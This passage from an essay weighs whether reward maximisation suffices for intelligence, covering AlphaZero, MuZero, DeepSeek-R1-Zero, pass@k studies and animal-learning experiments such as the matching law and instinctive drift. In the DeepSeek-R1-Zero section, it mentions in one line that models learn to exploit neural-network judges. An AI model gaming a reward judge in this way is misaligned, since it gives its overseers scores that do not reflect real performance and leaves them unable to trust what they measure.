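Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. A reward with partial marks can carry more than 1 bit. Bits also differ in value, since it is usually worth knowing whether a plan worked but not exactly how a hasty website comment was worded. Patel makes a similar point and adds that good training can keep p near 0.5, for example by setting harder problems as the model improves. This happened almost automatically for AlphaZero, which always played an opponent as good as itself.

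A reader who replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that DeepMind's AlphaGo got hundreds of bits per game, because it learned to copy the moves that its own search recommended. The search does give the network far more to learn from, but it works out its recommendations from the rules of Go and the network's existing estimates, so the extra bits come from calculation rather than more experience. A squirrel would need a good model of the forest before it could search in the same way.

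The most important reply is that an agent can learn from everything it observes, not only from reward. Suppose a squirrel gets a full bit of reward every second, 12 hours a day, for five years. That comes to about 79 million bits, roughly the data in 1,000 grayscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. The squirrel's eyes take in far more than that. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who has learned a great deal from running several companies, but very little of it from whether each one succeeded or failed.

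Silver and colleagues allow an agent to learn from extra signals, such as predicting observations, and results from EfficientZero and BBF confirm that this helps. The information argument therefore shows that reward can't be the main source of what an agent knows about a rich world, but reward could still be an adequate goal. For example, a squirrel may learn where oaks grow in order to eat, but it has to learn most of what it knows about oaks by looking at them.

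### Whether evolution counts as learning from reward

Some of an animal's knowledge, such as a newborn gazelle's readiness to run from lions, doesn't come from its own experience. Silver and colleagues say that such knowledge "cannot be acquired from experience", and attribute it to evolution in animals and to design in machines. This doesn't affect the demand claim, but the learning conjecture doesn't account for such knowledge unless evolution is itself a way of learning from reward.

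"Reward Is Enough" suggests that evolution might itself count as learning from reward, with reproductive success as the reward and mutation and the mixing of genes as the method of maximising it. Evolution would then account for the brain a baby is born with, and learning within a lifetime would account for how it becomes an adult's. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since each animal tries out a policy that its genes helped to build, and successful policies leave more copies. Engineers train some artificial agents in much the same way, including the maze robots in Lehman and Stanley's experiments.

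One problem with using this to defend the conjecture is that the reward in evolution was different. A squirrel's hunger is itself a product of evolution, so relief from hunger can't explain the brain the squirrel was born with.

Evolution also took a great deal of experience. If a million squirrels live in each of a million generations, for two years each, they accumulate two trillion squirrel-years of experience, far more than OpenAI Five needed. If evolution counts as reward learning, those years belong in the total. If it doesn't, squirrels learn quickly only because they start with a brain that reward learning did not build. A defender of the hypothesis can take either position, but can't cite evolution as proof that reward produces intelligence and then leave out those years when describing how fast animals learn.

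Counting evolution gives the conjecture a valuable example of a process guided by success and failure that produced general intelligence. But we can't tell from this example whether anyone could repeat the process in practice. Engineers can avoid most of the experience it would require by building in knowledge or training on human text, but then reward alone was not enough for the agent they built.

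### What inefficiency counts against

Slow learning is no evidence against the encoding claim, the demand claim or the robustness claim, since none of them is about how an agent acquired its policy. It may even support the demand claim, because cumulative reward counts the period when the agent is still learning. A squirrel that takes three winters to learn to bury nuts earns less than one that takes a single winter. To earn a high reward over a short life in a changing forest, a squirrel must therefore learn quickly or have innate knowledge that makes learning unnecessary. Sample efficiency would then be one of the abilities that a high reward requires.

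The learning conjecture is more vulnerable to this evidence, most of all when an agent starts from random behaviour, learns only from rare successes and failures, and has to practise in the physical world in real time. OpenAI Five could gather tens of thousands of years of Dota 2 experience because it practised in fast simulators, but a kitchen robot could not gather that much in real time. The evidence is much less damaging for agents that can practise in such simulators or that also learn by predicting what they observe.

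The Atari results are a good reason not to assume that learning from reward will always be as inefficient as it is now. A 500-fold saving, like the one between DQN and EfficientZero, would reduce ten thousand years of practice to twenty, about as long as a person takes to grow up. But the Atari results don't show that the same saving is possible in a world as rich as ours. Silver and colleagues guarantee nothing about sample efficiency, so neither figure would contradict their hypothesis.

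## What reward training has achieved with and without human data

An agent can skip most of this experience if engineers first train it on human writing. Systems trained this way are far more capable than any trained on reward alone, but it is harder to tell how much of their ability came from the reward.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without training on human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program played only against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

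AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The network starts with random parameters, so these outputs are useless at first. Before each move, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. The simulations favour moves with a high probability, moves that have led to promising positions, and moves that few simulations have tried. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to how often the simulations tried each move.

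Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 5%, but the move keeps leading to good positions, so 480 of the 800 simulations try it. Training then raises the move's probability towards 60%. The next search starts from this better guess and can use more of its simulations to explore what happens after the knight move. AlphaZero repeated this cycle over 44 million games of chess, played on 5,000 specialised processors.

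After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program that relies on features and opening moves chosen by people. In a 100-game match at the end of training, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. During training it also discovered all 12 of the most popular human openings on its own.

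### What AlphaZero's designers supplied

Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe this as learning "tabula rasa", with no knowledge of each game except its rules, though their own list of what they supplied is slightly longer. They gave the network a grid structure to match the board, and they gave the search perfect knowledge of the rules so that it could work out the position after any sequence of moves. They also adjusted the randomness in AlphaZero's play to the typical number of legal moves in each game, and counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws.

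Roitblat thinks the human contribution was much larger than this. In TechTalks, he points out that AlphaZero never had to learn that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it could not pile up the stones or throw the board on the floor, because moves were the only actions it had. He compares AlphaZero's training to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments, in which pigeons learned to peck a lit disc for grain. Researchers discovered only years later that pigeons in a dark box will peck a lit disc without any reward, so the experimenters had unknowingly picked a task that suited pigeons.

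The objection is partly right, but it treats two very different things as knowledge. An environment that blocks illegal moves doesn't give AlphaZero knowledge of the game, just as being unable to walk through a tree trunk doesn't give a squirrel knowledge of physics. AlphaZero also had a copy of the rules inside its search, so it could find out exactly what a move would lead to without playing it, whereas a squirrel has no perfect simulator of the forest.

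### MuZero

DeepMind's later system MuZero had to do without the simulator, so it was designed to learn a model of each game as it played (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). One part of MuZero turns the current position into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A second part uses a hidden state and a possible move to predict the reward and the next hidden state. A third part predicts good moves and the final result from any hidden state. A search like AlphaZero's can then use these predictions instead of the rules.

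Training compares the predictions, up to five moves ahead, with what happened and with what the search recommended. The hidden state need not describe the board if the predictions based on it are right. Similarly, a squirrel's model of a branch could ignore the number of leaves if it predicted whether the branch would hold.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same algorithm also learned 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times the human tester's after 20 billion frames per game. The Atari results are a good answer to Roitblat's complaint that AlphaZero's method applied only to certain board games. MuZero is also a good answer to his complaint that a general intelligence would have to formulate its own representations, because nobody designed MuZero's hidden states.

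MuZero is only a partial answer, though, because it still received a list of the legal moves in the actual position. It had no such list for the positions it simulated during its search, but it soon learned to avoid illegal moves there because they never occurred in the games it trained on. People also designed the search and chose to give MuZero the last 100 positions in chess so that it could predict draws by repetition. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

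A more serious limit is that each game required a new network. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that an AlphaZero network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well. The learning method works for many games, but each agent it produces is a specialist, whereas the learning conjecture is about agents that are themselves general.

### How far reward alone has gone

Later agents have learned without human examples in richer worlds. The XLand agent played many simple games, and Dreamer found diamonds in Minecraft. According to the newsletter post *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, Silver confirmed in an interview that DeepMind had also used reinforcement learning to discover a new reinforcement learning algorithm, which outperformed all those that people had designed. This removes another human contribution of the kind Roitblat lists, though someone still has to choose the environments in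 which the system tries out its algorithms.

No agent is known to have learned a human language, or anything like general intelligence, from reward alone. Silver and Sutton largely concede this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They list successes in backgammon, poker, StarCraft II, Rubik's cube and data-centre cooling, but write that such agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended real-world problems.

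This means the learning conjecture still has no example of what it predicts, unless we count evolution. That doesn't refute the conjecture. A chess program has no use for words, so we shouldn't expect it to learn any, and a defender can reasonably say that none of these environments was rich enough.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Language models acquire their general abilities in pretraining, which produces a base model before any reward is given. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a base model of 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens. They trained it with reward on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During this training they showed it no worked solutions. They rewarded it for correct final answers, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places.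 They did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made each answer more or less likely according to its "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16

Suppose 2 of the 16 answers are correct. Leaving aside the reward for format, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so training makes answers like the two correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

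Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" more often. Nobody rewarded these habits directly. They arose because they helped the model get correct answers, as the reward-is-enough hypothesis would lead us to expect. However, the model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing.

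Guo and colleagues call their method "pure reinforcement learning", but in an appendix they credit much of its success to pretraining. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions, and reward training could select the good ones. Some of the web pages in its training data contained answers by OpenAI's models. A randomly initialized network would have given reward training almost no good solutions to select. If it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would write any particular ten-token answer on average once in 10⁵⁰ attempts.

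### Whether the base model could already do it

This account of DeepSeek-R1-Zero resembles Roitblat's claim that rewards "select among available alternatives but they cannot create those alternatives". Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested something close to it. They let models attempt the same problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

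pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts is about 92%. A model that nearly always fails may therefore be able to solve a problem, but only unreliably.

Reward training can raise a model's score on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. For example, it could make a model much better at problem A but make it stop using the only approach that works on problem B.

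| | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average, 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from two families, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, with versions given reward training on mathematics. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had more attempts, usually between tens and hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. Experiments with programming and visual reasoning gave similar results.

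With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. To check, the researchers took the hardest questions that the models had solved in one set of school mathematics problems and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. The base model had produced valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 questions it had solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in programming, where the code has to pass a series of tests.

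They also found that the base models already gave a reasonably high probability to the reasoning that the trained models produced. By contrast, a model trained to copy a stronger model's output could solve problems that its base model could not. In these experiments, imitation added new abilities, while reward training only made existing ones more reliable.

This is strong evidence about the training methods of early 2025, but weaker evidence that reward can never create an ability. Whether an ability is "already there" depends on how many attempts we allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible in practice. That cutoff is sensible, but it means that raising a success rate from one in a billion to one in two should count as creating an ability.

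### Longer training and harder problems

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and relied too much on mathematics, on which base models had already been heavily trained. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Its success rate on the logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points. The trained model also solved some kinds of problem on which the original model failed however many attempts it made.

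The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On some mathematics benchmarks, Liu and colleagues also found that training didn't improve results, or even worsened them, when the models had many attempts. The clearest gains came on tasks that the original model was bad at. But that model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it wasn't a plain base model.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studied this question using artificial reasoning problems, so that the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining. Reward training increased what the models could solve in 128 attempts only if the problems were somewhat harder than those in pretraining. It added little when the problems were familiar, and it failed when they were far too hard. It could transfer a skill to a new kind of setting, but only if pretraining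 had included at least a little material from that setting.

These results make sense if reward training builds on partial successes. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. With 128 attempts, it has about a 0.01% chance of success, so it counts as unable to solve the problem under pass@128. Training directly on such problems would be almost useless, since almost no group of 16 answers would contain a correct one.

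Suppose the model first practises on five-step problems. It solves these once in 32 attempts, so about 40% of its groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. If this practice raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will solve the 20-step problem 12% of the time. Reward has selected only among steps the model could already take, but the model can now solve a problem that it practically never solved before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take models beyond the abilities of their base models.

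Roitblat's claim is therefore true of basic actions but misleading about what an agent can build from them. No reward will make a mouse fly, because a mouse has no wings. But with about 30 legal moves at each turn, chess has roughly 10¹¹⁸ possible sequences of 80 moves, and AlphaZero's network, which started out random, had no initial tendency to play good ones. Its training could be called "selection" from those sequences only in the loose sense that writing a novel is selecting letters from the alphabet. Natural selection, which Roitblat uses as his model, also produces new things by repeatedly selecting small variations and varying the results.

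### Proofs that were not in the data

Mathematics is a severe test of whether AI can go beyond its human data, because a proof of an open problem can't have been in the training text. It also suits reward training, since a computer can check a formal proof without human judgement. According to Silver and Sutton, DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

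In 2026, AI systems proved open problems in mathematics, which shows that systems trained on human writing can do more than repeat what people have already written. But a proof doesn't show how much reward contributed. The success might have come from reward training, a larger base model, or a very long search that combined known ideas. To separate these explanations, a developer could run the base model on the same problem with the same tools and as much computing, much as Yue and colleagues tested smaller models. AlphaProof has a clearer division between human and self-generated data, but it too started with human proofs.

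### What "enough" means after pretraining

It is somewhat misleading to say that reward was enough for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to learn mathematics, because its base model had already been trained on a large amount of human-written text, including many solutions to mathematics problems. Reward may explain why the model finally became good at mathematics, but it does not explain where the model got most of its technique.

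In 2021, Silver and colleagues argued that human data is not enough, because supervised learning from it could not produce an intelligence able to pursue "non-human goals in non-human environments". They added that learning from a fixed data set would work only for problems already largely solved in the data. An agent that interacts with its environment can instead find and correct the most important gaps in its knowledge.

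Later evidence partly supports the hypothesis. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof both improved greatly when they could act and receive feedback. But most of their generality came from imitating human data, which counts against the idea that general abilities will come from reward. Silver and Sutton themselves credit language models with "a sweeping level of generality" and say that researchers largely abandoned learning from experience because human data produced more general agents.

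In pretraining, engineers choose the text and directly train a language model to predict it. If the model had instead started with a simple reward and discovered that reading helped it, a defender would have a good reply, that human writing is simply part of a rich environment. The defender could cite the 2021 paper, which mentions libraries among the things that shape a person's abilities, and Silver and Sutton, who note that a dog learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience.

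Calling each correct prediction a reward would make pretraining a case of reward maximisation only in the sense that everything is. Rewarding every correct word is very close to rewarding every grammatical sentence, and Silver and colleagues set such rewards aside when they conceded the encoding claim.

"Reward Is Enough" also allows for additional signals, such as predictions of observations, which gives the defender a better argument because pretraining is a form of prediction. But a squirrel that predicts what it will see learns about trees and weather, while a language model learns to predict explanations, proofs, plans and other products of human intelligence. Even if pretraining on human text is the best way to build an intelligent machine, it can't show how intelligence arises from reward in a world without intelligent writers.

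### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton think that human data will soon be a small part of what AI systems learn from. They predict agents that learn over months or years rather than in short conversations, act on the world through sensors and machines as well as text, and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. They argue that an agent trained to imitate human reasoning will inherit human mistakes. An agent trained this way 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People moved beyond each of these views by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think AI will have to do the same.

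They also want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. An expert who reads a cake recipe and gives it a mark is judging it in advance, and an agent trained on such marks can't discover recipes that the expert underrates. Someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty provides what they call a "grounded" reward. Exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide measurements also provide grounded rewards.

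The essay mentions, but doesn't rely on, the argument that a single such reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence. An agent that pursued one fixed reward would not do whatever its users wanted. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that a neural network could choose and combine measurements to suit each request. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction would help correct it. This seems a sensible way to build a useful assistant, but it moves away from the simple rewards of the 2021 paper. A network that can turn "improve my fitness" into a suitable reward already has some of the intelligence that the reward is supposed to produce.

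Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the largest attempt so far to test these ideas. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major investment), and by September it had hired six senior people it calls cofounders. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, as Kahn reports. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing but had no product yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. These reports contain no experimental results that would support or undermine the conjecture.

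Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed hope their company, Oak Lab, will build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this problem is "totally curable" with a method he and Javed have worked on.

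Sutton and Javed also call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because they think the world is vastly more complicated than any simulator. If they are right, Oak Lab's agents can't rely on the kind of fast simulators that let AlphaZero play 44 million games of chess, and will have to learn from far less experience. Success under those conditions would be much better evidence for the learning conjecture than another victory in a simulated game, provided that the agents didn't start from a model trained on human writing.

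## Whether animals and people maximise reward

The reward-is-enough hypothesis also covers natural intelligence. Psychologists have been rewarding animals in laboratories for more than a century, and their experiments often contradict the simple idea that an animal maximises the food it gets. A defender of the hypothesis can usually answer that the animal's reward includes something besides food, such as rest, information or reproductive success. This is a good answer if someone can measure the additional reward separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, but otherwise it only protects the hypothesis from refutation.

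### Skinner, Chomsky and economic man

Skinner explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement, meaning the rewards that had followed similar behaviour in the past. *Verbal Behavior* (1957) extended this explanation to language. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied in a 1959 review that Skinner was inferring the rewards after the fact. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what a pigeon's reward is because the experimenter delivers it. But Skinner wrote that people talk to themselves, or write for readers they will never meet, because doing so reinforces them. Chomsky thought that "reinforces" in such sentences meant little more than "pleases" or "interests", so the scientific word added nothing.

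Silver and colleagues expected the comparison with behaviourism, and replied that reinforcement learning differs from it "in allowing an agent to construct and use internal state", such as memories. Glukhov, in *Reward Is Not Enough*, objects that even Skinner's radical behaviourism accepted that organisms have internal states, and only denied that they were the main explanation of behaviour. That seems a little unfair to Silver and colleagues, because an agent that builds a model of a maze and uses it to plan a route works very differently from one that repeats whatever earned food. But their reply doesn't address Chomsky's complaint, because we still have to find out what a squirrel's reward is, however good its memory.

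Glukhov also compares the hypothesis to economic man, the imaginary person who always seeks the most wealth. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, to whom Glukhov traces the idea, claimed only that it predicts the effects of pursuing wealth, not the rest of human life. Even within economics, orderly results are weak evidence of clever maximisers. Glukhov cites simulated markets that behave believably even though their traders have "zero intelligence", and concludes that the market's rules account for most of this behaviour.

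### The matching law

Some of the best tests of maximisation come from pigeons choosing between two keys. In 1961, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein gave each key its own timer, which made food available after intervals of varying length. The food then waited until the pigeon next pecked that key. The pigeons divided their pecks in the same proportion as the rewards they received:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

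Here B₁ and B₂ are the rates of pecking at the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the rates of reward from them. A pigeon that gets 40 rewards an hour from the left key and 20 from the right makes two-thirds of its pecks on the left. Researchers have found this relation, the matching law, in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and people, according to *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*. In most studies, though, animals choose the better option somewhat less often than the law predicts.

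Matching can be consistent with maximising reward. When food stays available at both keys until collected, an animal gets more by checking the poorer key now and then, and matching is close to the best strategy, as *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* notes. To distinguish matching from maximising, researchers needed a situation in which matching earns the animal less food.

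Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, describes a choice problem that we can retell with a squirrel and two trees. On each turn, the squirrel searches under one tree. Under the oak, it always has a 3% chance of finding a nut. When no nut is waiting under the beech, the beech has a 2% chance of dropping one each turn, wherever the squirrel is. That nut stays there until the squirrel comes for it.

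| Rule | What the squirrel does | Nuts per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | Searches the oak 12 times, then the beech once | 4.55 |
| Take the better odds each turn | Alternates between the trees | 3.48 |
| Match | Chooses the beech about two turns in three | 3.00 |

The matching squirrel here chooses a tree at random on each turn. Matching requires both trees to yield nuts at the same rate per visit. The oak always yields a nut on 3% of visits, so the squirrel must visit the beech often enough to bring the beech's average down to 3% too. It then gets 3 nuts per 100 turns, the same as if it visited only the oak. The maximising squirrel goes to the beech only after 12 turns away, when its chance of finding a nut there has risen to 23%. Going sooner would gain it little, because any nut it found would have waited for it anyway.

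Herrnstein and Gene Heyman ran an experiment of this kind in 1979, with one timed key and one key that gave food with a fixed chance per peck. Prelec reports that the pigeons roughly matched, with some bias towards the fixed-chance key, and gave up about 60 rewards an hour, or 30% of their total. Two of the four birds used both keys often. These two received an average of 269 rewards an hour from both keys together when the timed key offered 90, and 271 when it offered 240. They pecked more at the timed key when it offered more, and lost almost as much food at the other key as they gained.

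### Adding rest and effort to the reward

Howard Rachlin and other defenders of maximisation suggested that the pigeons were also maximising leisure. A timed key needs only occasional pecks, so it leaves more time for other things. Prelec answered that leisure can't explain how a pigeon divides its pecks. If it moved one peck from the timed key to the fixed-chance key, it would work and rest just as much but get more food. Any pigeon that values food should make that change, however much it values rest. A defender could treat rest at one key as a different good from rest at the other, but then what the pigeon wants would change whenever the experimenter changed the keys. In a reply to critics, Prelec (1983) added that the problem does not come from assuming that every reward is worth the same amount.

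The defenders did test their explanation, however. Green, Rachlin and Hanson (1983), in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio‐Interval Schedules*, designed a choice in which leisure hardly mattered. Pecks at one key counted only towards that key's food, while pecks at the other counted towards food at both. Maximisation predicts a strong preference for the second key, and the pigeons showed it. This independent check supports the leisure explanation, but not conclusively, because replacing the timer with a count of pecks may also have made the better choice easier to learn.

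It is harder to defend maximisation by counting effort as part of the reward. Prelec describes a 1976 experiment by William Vaughan in which a key delivered 60 rewards an hour as long as the pigeon pecked at least 60 times. Six birds averaged 65 pecks a minute, or 3,900 an hour. If pecking is tiring, counting effort puts the birds even further from maximising reward. A defender can say that pecking has some value of its own. Prelec proposes testing this by rewarding short pauses instead of pecks, with the same limit on food. A bird that maximised a fixed combination of food, pecking and rest should then peck as much as before, which Prelec finds hard to believe.

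Another defence is that pigeons discount the future heavily. A pigeon that cares mainly about the next few seconds may take food now and lose more later, and *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?* (1988) describes such choices as maximising with discounted rewards. Discounting is already part of the usual definition of what a reinforcement learning agent maximises, so this defence is not ad hoc. But a discount rate chosen to fit the pigeon's pecks would not show that the pigeon maximises reward, so researchers should measure the rate in a separate experiment, for example by offering a little food now or more food later, and use it to predict how the pigeon divides its pecks.

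### Why a reward learner might match

An animal may also match because it learns from reward imperfectly. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, prove that a learner trying to maximise its average reward will end up matching if it ignores how its past choices affect what it can get now. The squirrel with the two trees would notice that the beech yielded plenty after a long absence and go there more often, without realising that its absence was the reason. It would stop shifting only when the two trees yielded equally well.

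Matching may be a reasonable shortcut. *Matching provides efficient decisions* reports simulations in which matching collected 86.7% of the possible reward after evaluating the options once, while maximising needed an average of 29 evaluations to do as well. An animal with little time to learn could therefore do better by matching. But a defender of the hypothesis who says that the pigeons did as well as their limits allowed would have to measure those limits separately.

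*Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* simulated different ways of dividing pecks between the two kinds of key and found that matching occurred whichever preference was simulated. The pigeon's choices affect both sides of the matching equation, so the equation can hold even if the pigeon isn't following it as a rule. This weakens the case for matching as a theory of choice, but the pigeons in Herrnstein and Heyman's experiment still missed out on 60 rewards an hour.

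The experiments refute the claim that pigeons always maximise food. They count more against the learning conjecture than against the demand claim, because they show that an animal can learn from reward and still settle on a habit much worse than the best one.

### Learning a maze without food

Animals also learn things they aren't rewarded for learning. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats in a maze. The first group found food at the end every day and got steadily faster. The second never found food and improved little. The third found none until the 11th day. *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory, recounts that these rats then quickly caught up with the first group and even overtook it. They had apparently been learning the layout but had no reason to hurry before the food appeared. Psychologists call this latent learning.

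A defender can say that the rats found leaving the maze rewarding. *Tell me why* itself explains the second group's slight improvement this way. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, which reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks, calls it an error to say that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. Researchers could test the explanation by giving rats a choice of two routes without food, one of which led out sooner. If the rats preferred the quicker route, getting out would have some value to them. Without a test like this, the explanation fits the result but is still a guess.

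Tolman thought that the rats formed a mental map, and later tested whether rats would take a new shortcut when their usual path was blocked. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, found that the shortcut result replicates poorly. Rats may learn a maze without food but still lack a map that would let them work out new routes.

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, found something similar to latent learning inside the brain. Thirsty mice ran through two virtual corridors with different wall patterns, such as leaves and circles, and got water in only one. Other mice, which were not kept thirsty, ran through the same corridors without a reward. The researchers recorded up to about 90,000 neurons at once. In both groups, many neurons in the visual cortex came to respond more strongly to one pattern than to the other.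 Mice that saw only simple gratings did not show these changes, so running in virtual reality alone did not cause them. A signal that predicted reward appeared only in the mice that got water. Mice with earlier unrewarded practice learned a later task faster.

This is good evidence that brains learn a lot about what they see without a reward for each thing learned. It contradicts a simple theory in which reward drives all learning. But Silver and colleagues say only that perception serves reward, and they explicitly allow agents to learn by predicting observations. Such learning can still serve reward, because a mouse that can already tell leaves from circles can find water faster if one of them is later paired with it.

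### Adding information to the reward

Perhaps the animals were maximising information as well as food. Experimenters can test this by varying information while keeping food the same. The defence would be circular if the only evidence that information was a reward were that the animals had learned something.

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes a 1974 experiment in which pigeons chose between an option that always gave food and one that gave food half the time. When the uncertain option showed a green light before food and a red light before no food, the pigeons preferred it, although it gave them half as much food. When the lights no longer predicted the food, they strongly preferred the certain option. The lights didn't help the pigeons get more food, so the birds seem to have valued either the information itself or something that came with it.

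This makes it reasonable to add information to the reward, because we can see what happens when someone removes it. But the addition also creates a problem for the hypothesis. If pigeons will give up half their food for useless information, then they don't maximise food alone, and an explanation of their intelligence has to include their desire for information.

### Animals that drifted back to instinct

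Keller and Marian Breland commercially trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species using Skinner's methods. This often worked well, but *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes repeated failures in which an animal learned what to do for food and then gradually stopped doing it.

They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each food reward. At first a pig ran back and forth eagerly. Over weeks or months it slowed down, dropping the coin, pushing it along the ground with its snout and tossing it in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and didn't earn enough to eat. This happened with pig after pig. A raccoon learned to put one coin in a box, but when it had to deposit two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in and out. Some chickens, trained to peck toy capsules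 off a slide towards customers, dragged them into the cage and hammered them on the floor.

Breland and Breland called this "instinctive drift" because the animals drifted towards what their species does to get food in the wild. Pigs root in the ground, and chickens break open seed pods. A raccoon's rubbing may help it remove a crayfish's shell.

Counting effort as part of the reward makes these cases harder to reconcile with maximisation, because the new behaviour took more work and delayed the food. Making the animals hungrier only strengthened it. Counting fitness, the expected number of offspring, is more promising, since rooting probably helped wild pigs survive, and biologists can test that by watching them. But then natural selection explains why the pig has the instinct, and the pig in front of the piggy bank is still losing food. An animal can inherit knowledge that helped its ancestors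 reproduce without maximising anything it receives in its own lifetime.

A defender could instead say that rooting is rewarding in itself. If so, a well-fed pig might press a lever just for a chance to push a coin around. That would be a fair test, but citing the rooting as proof that the pig enjoys rooting would invite Chomsky's complaint again. Even if the test succeeded, the reward-is-enough hypothesis would need the pig's rewards to include specific food-gathering movements, which is very different from a simple reward for a full stomach.

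### Dopamine and prediction errors

The strongest biological evidence for reinforcement learning comes from neurons that release the chemical dopamine. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague found that these neurons behave much like a quantity in a standard learning algorithm, the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the reward the animal expected from its previous situation s, and V(s′) is the reward it expects from its new situation s′. δ is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse, and the algorithm raises or lowers V(s) accordingly.

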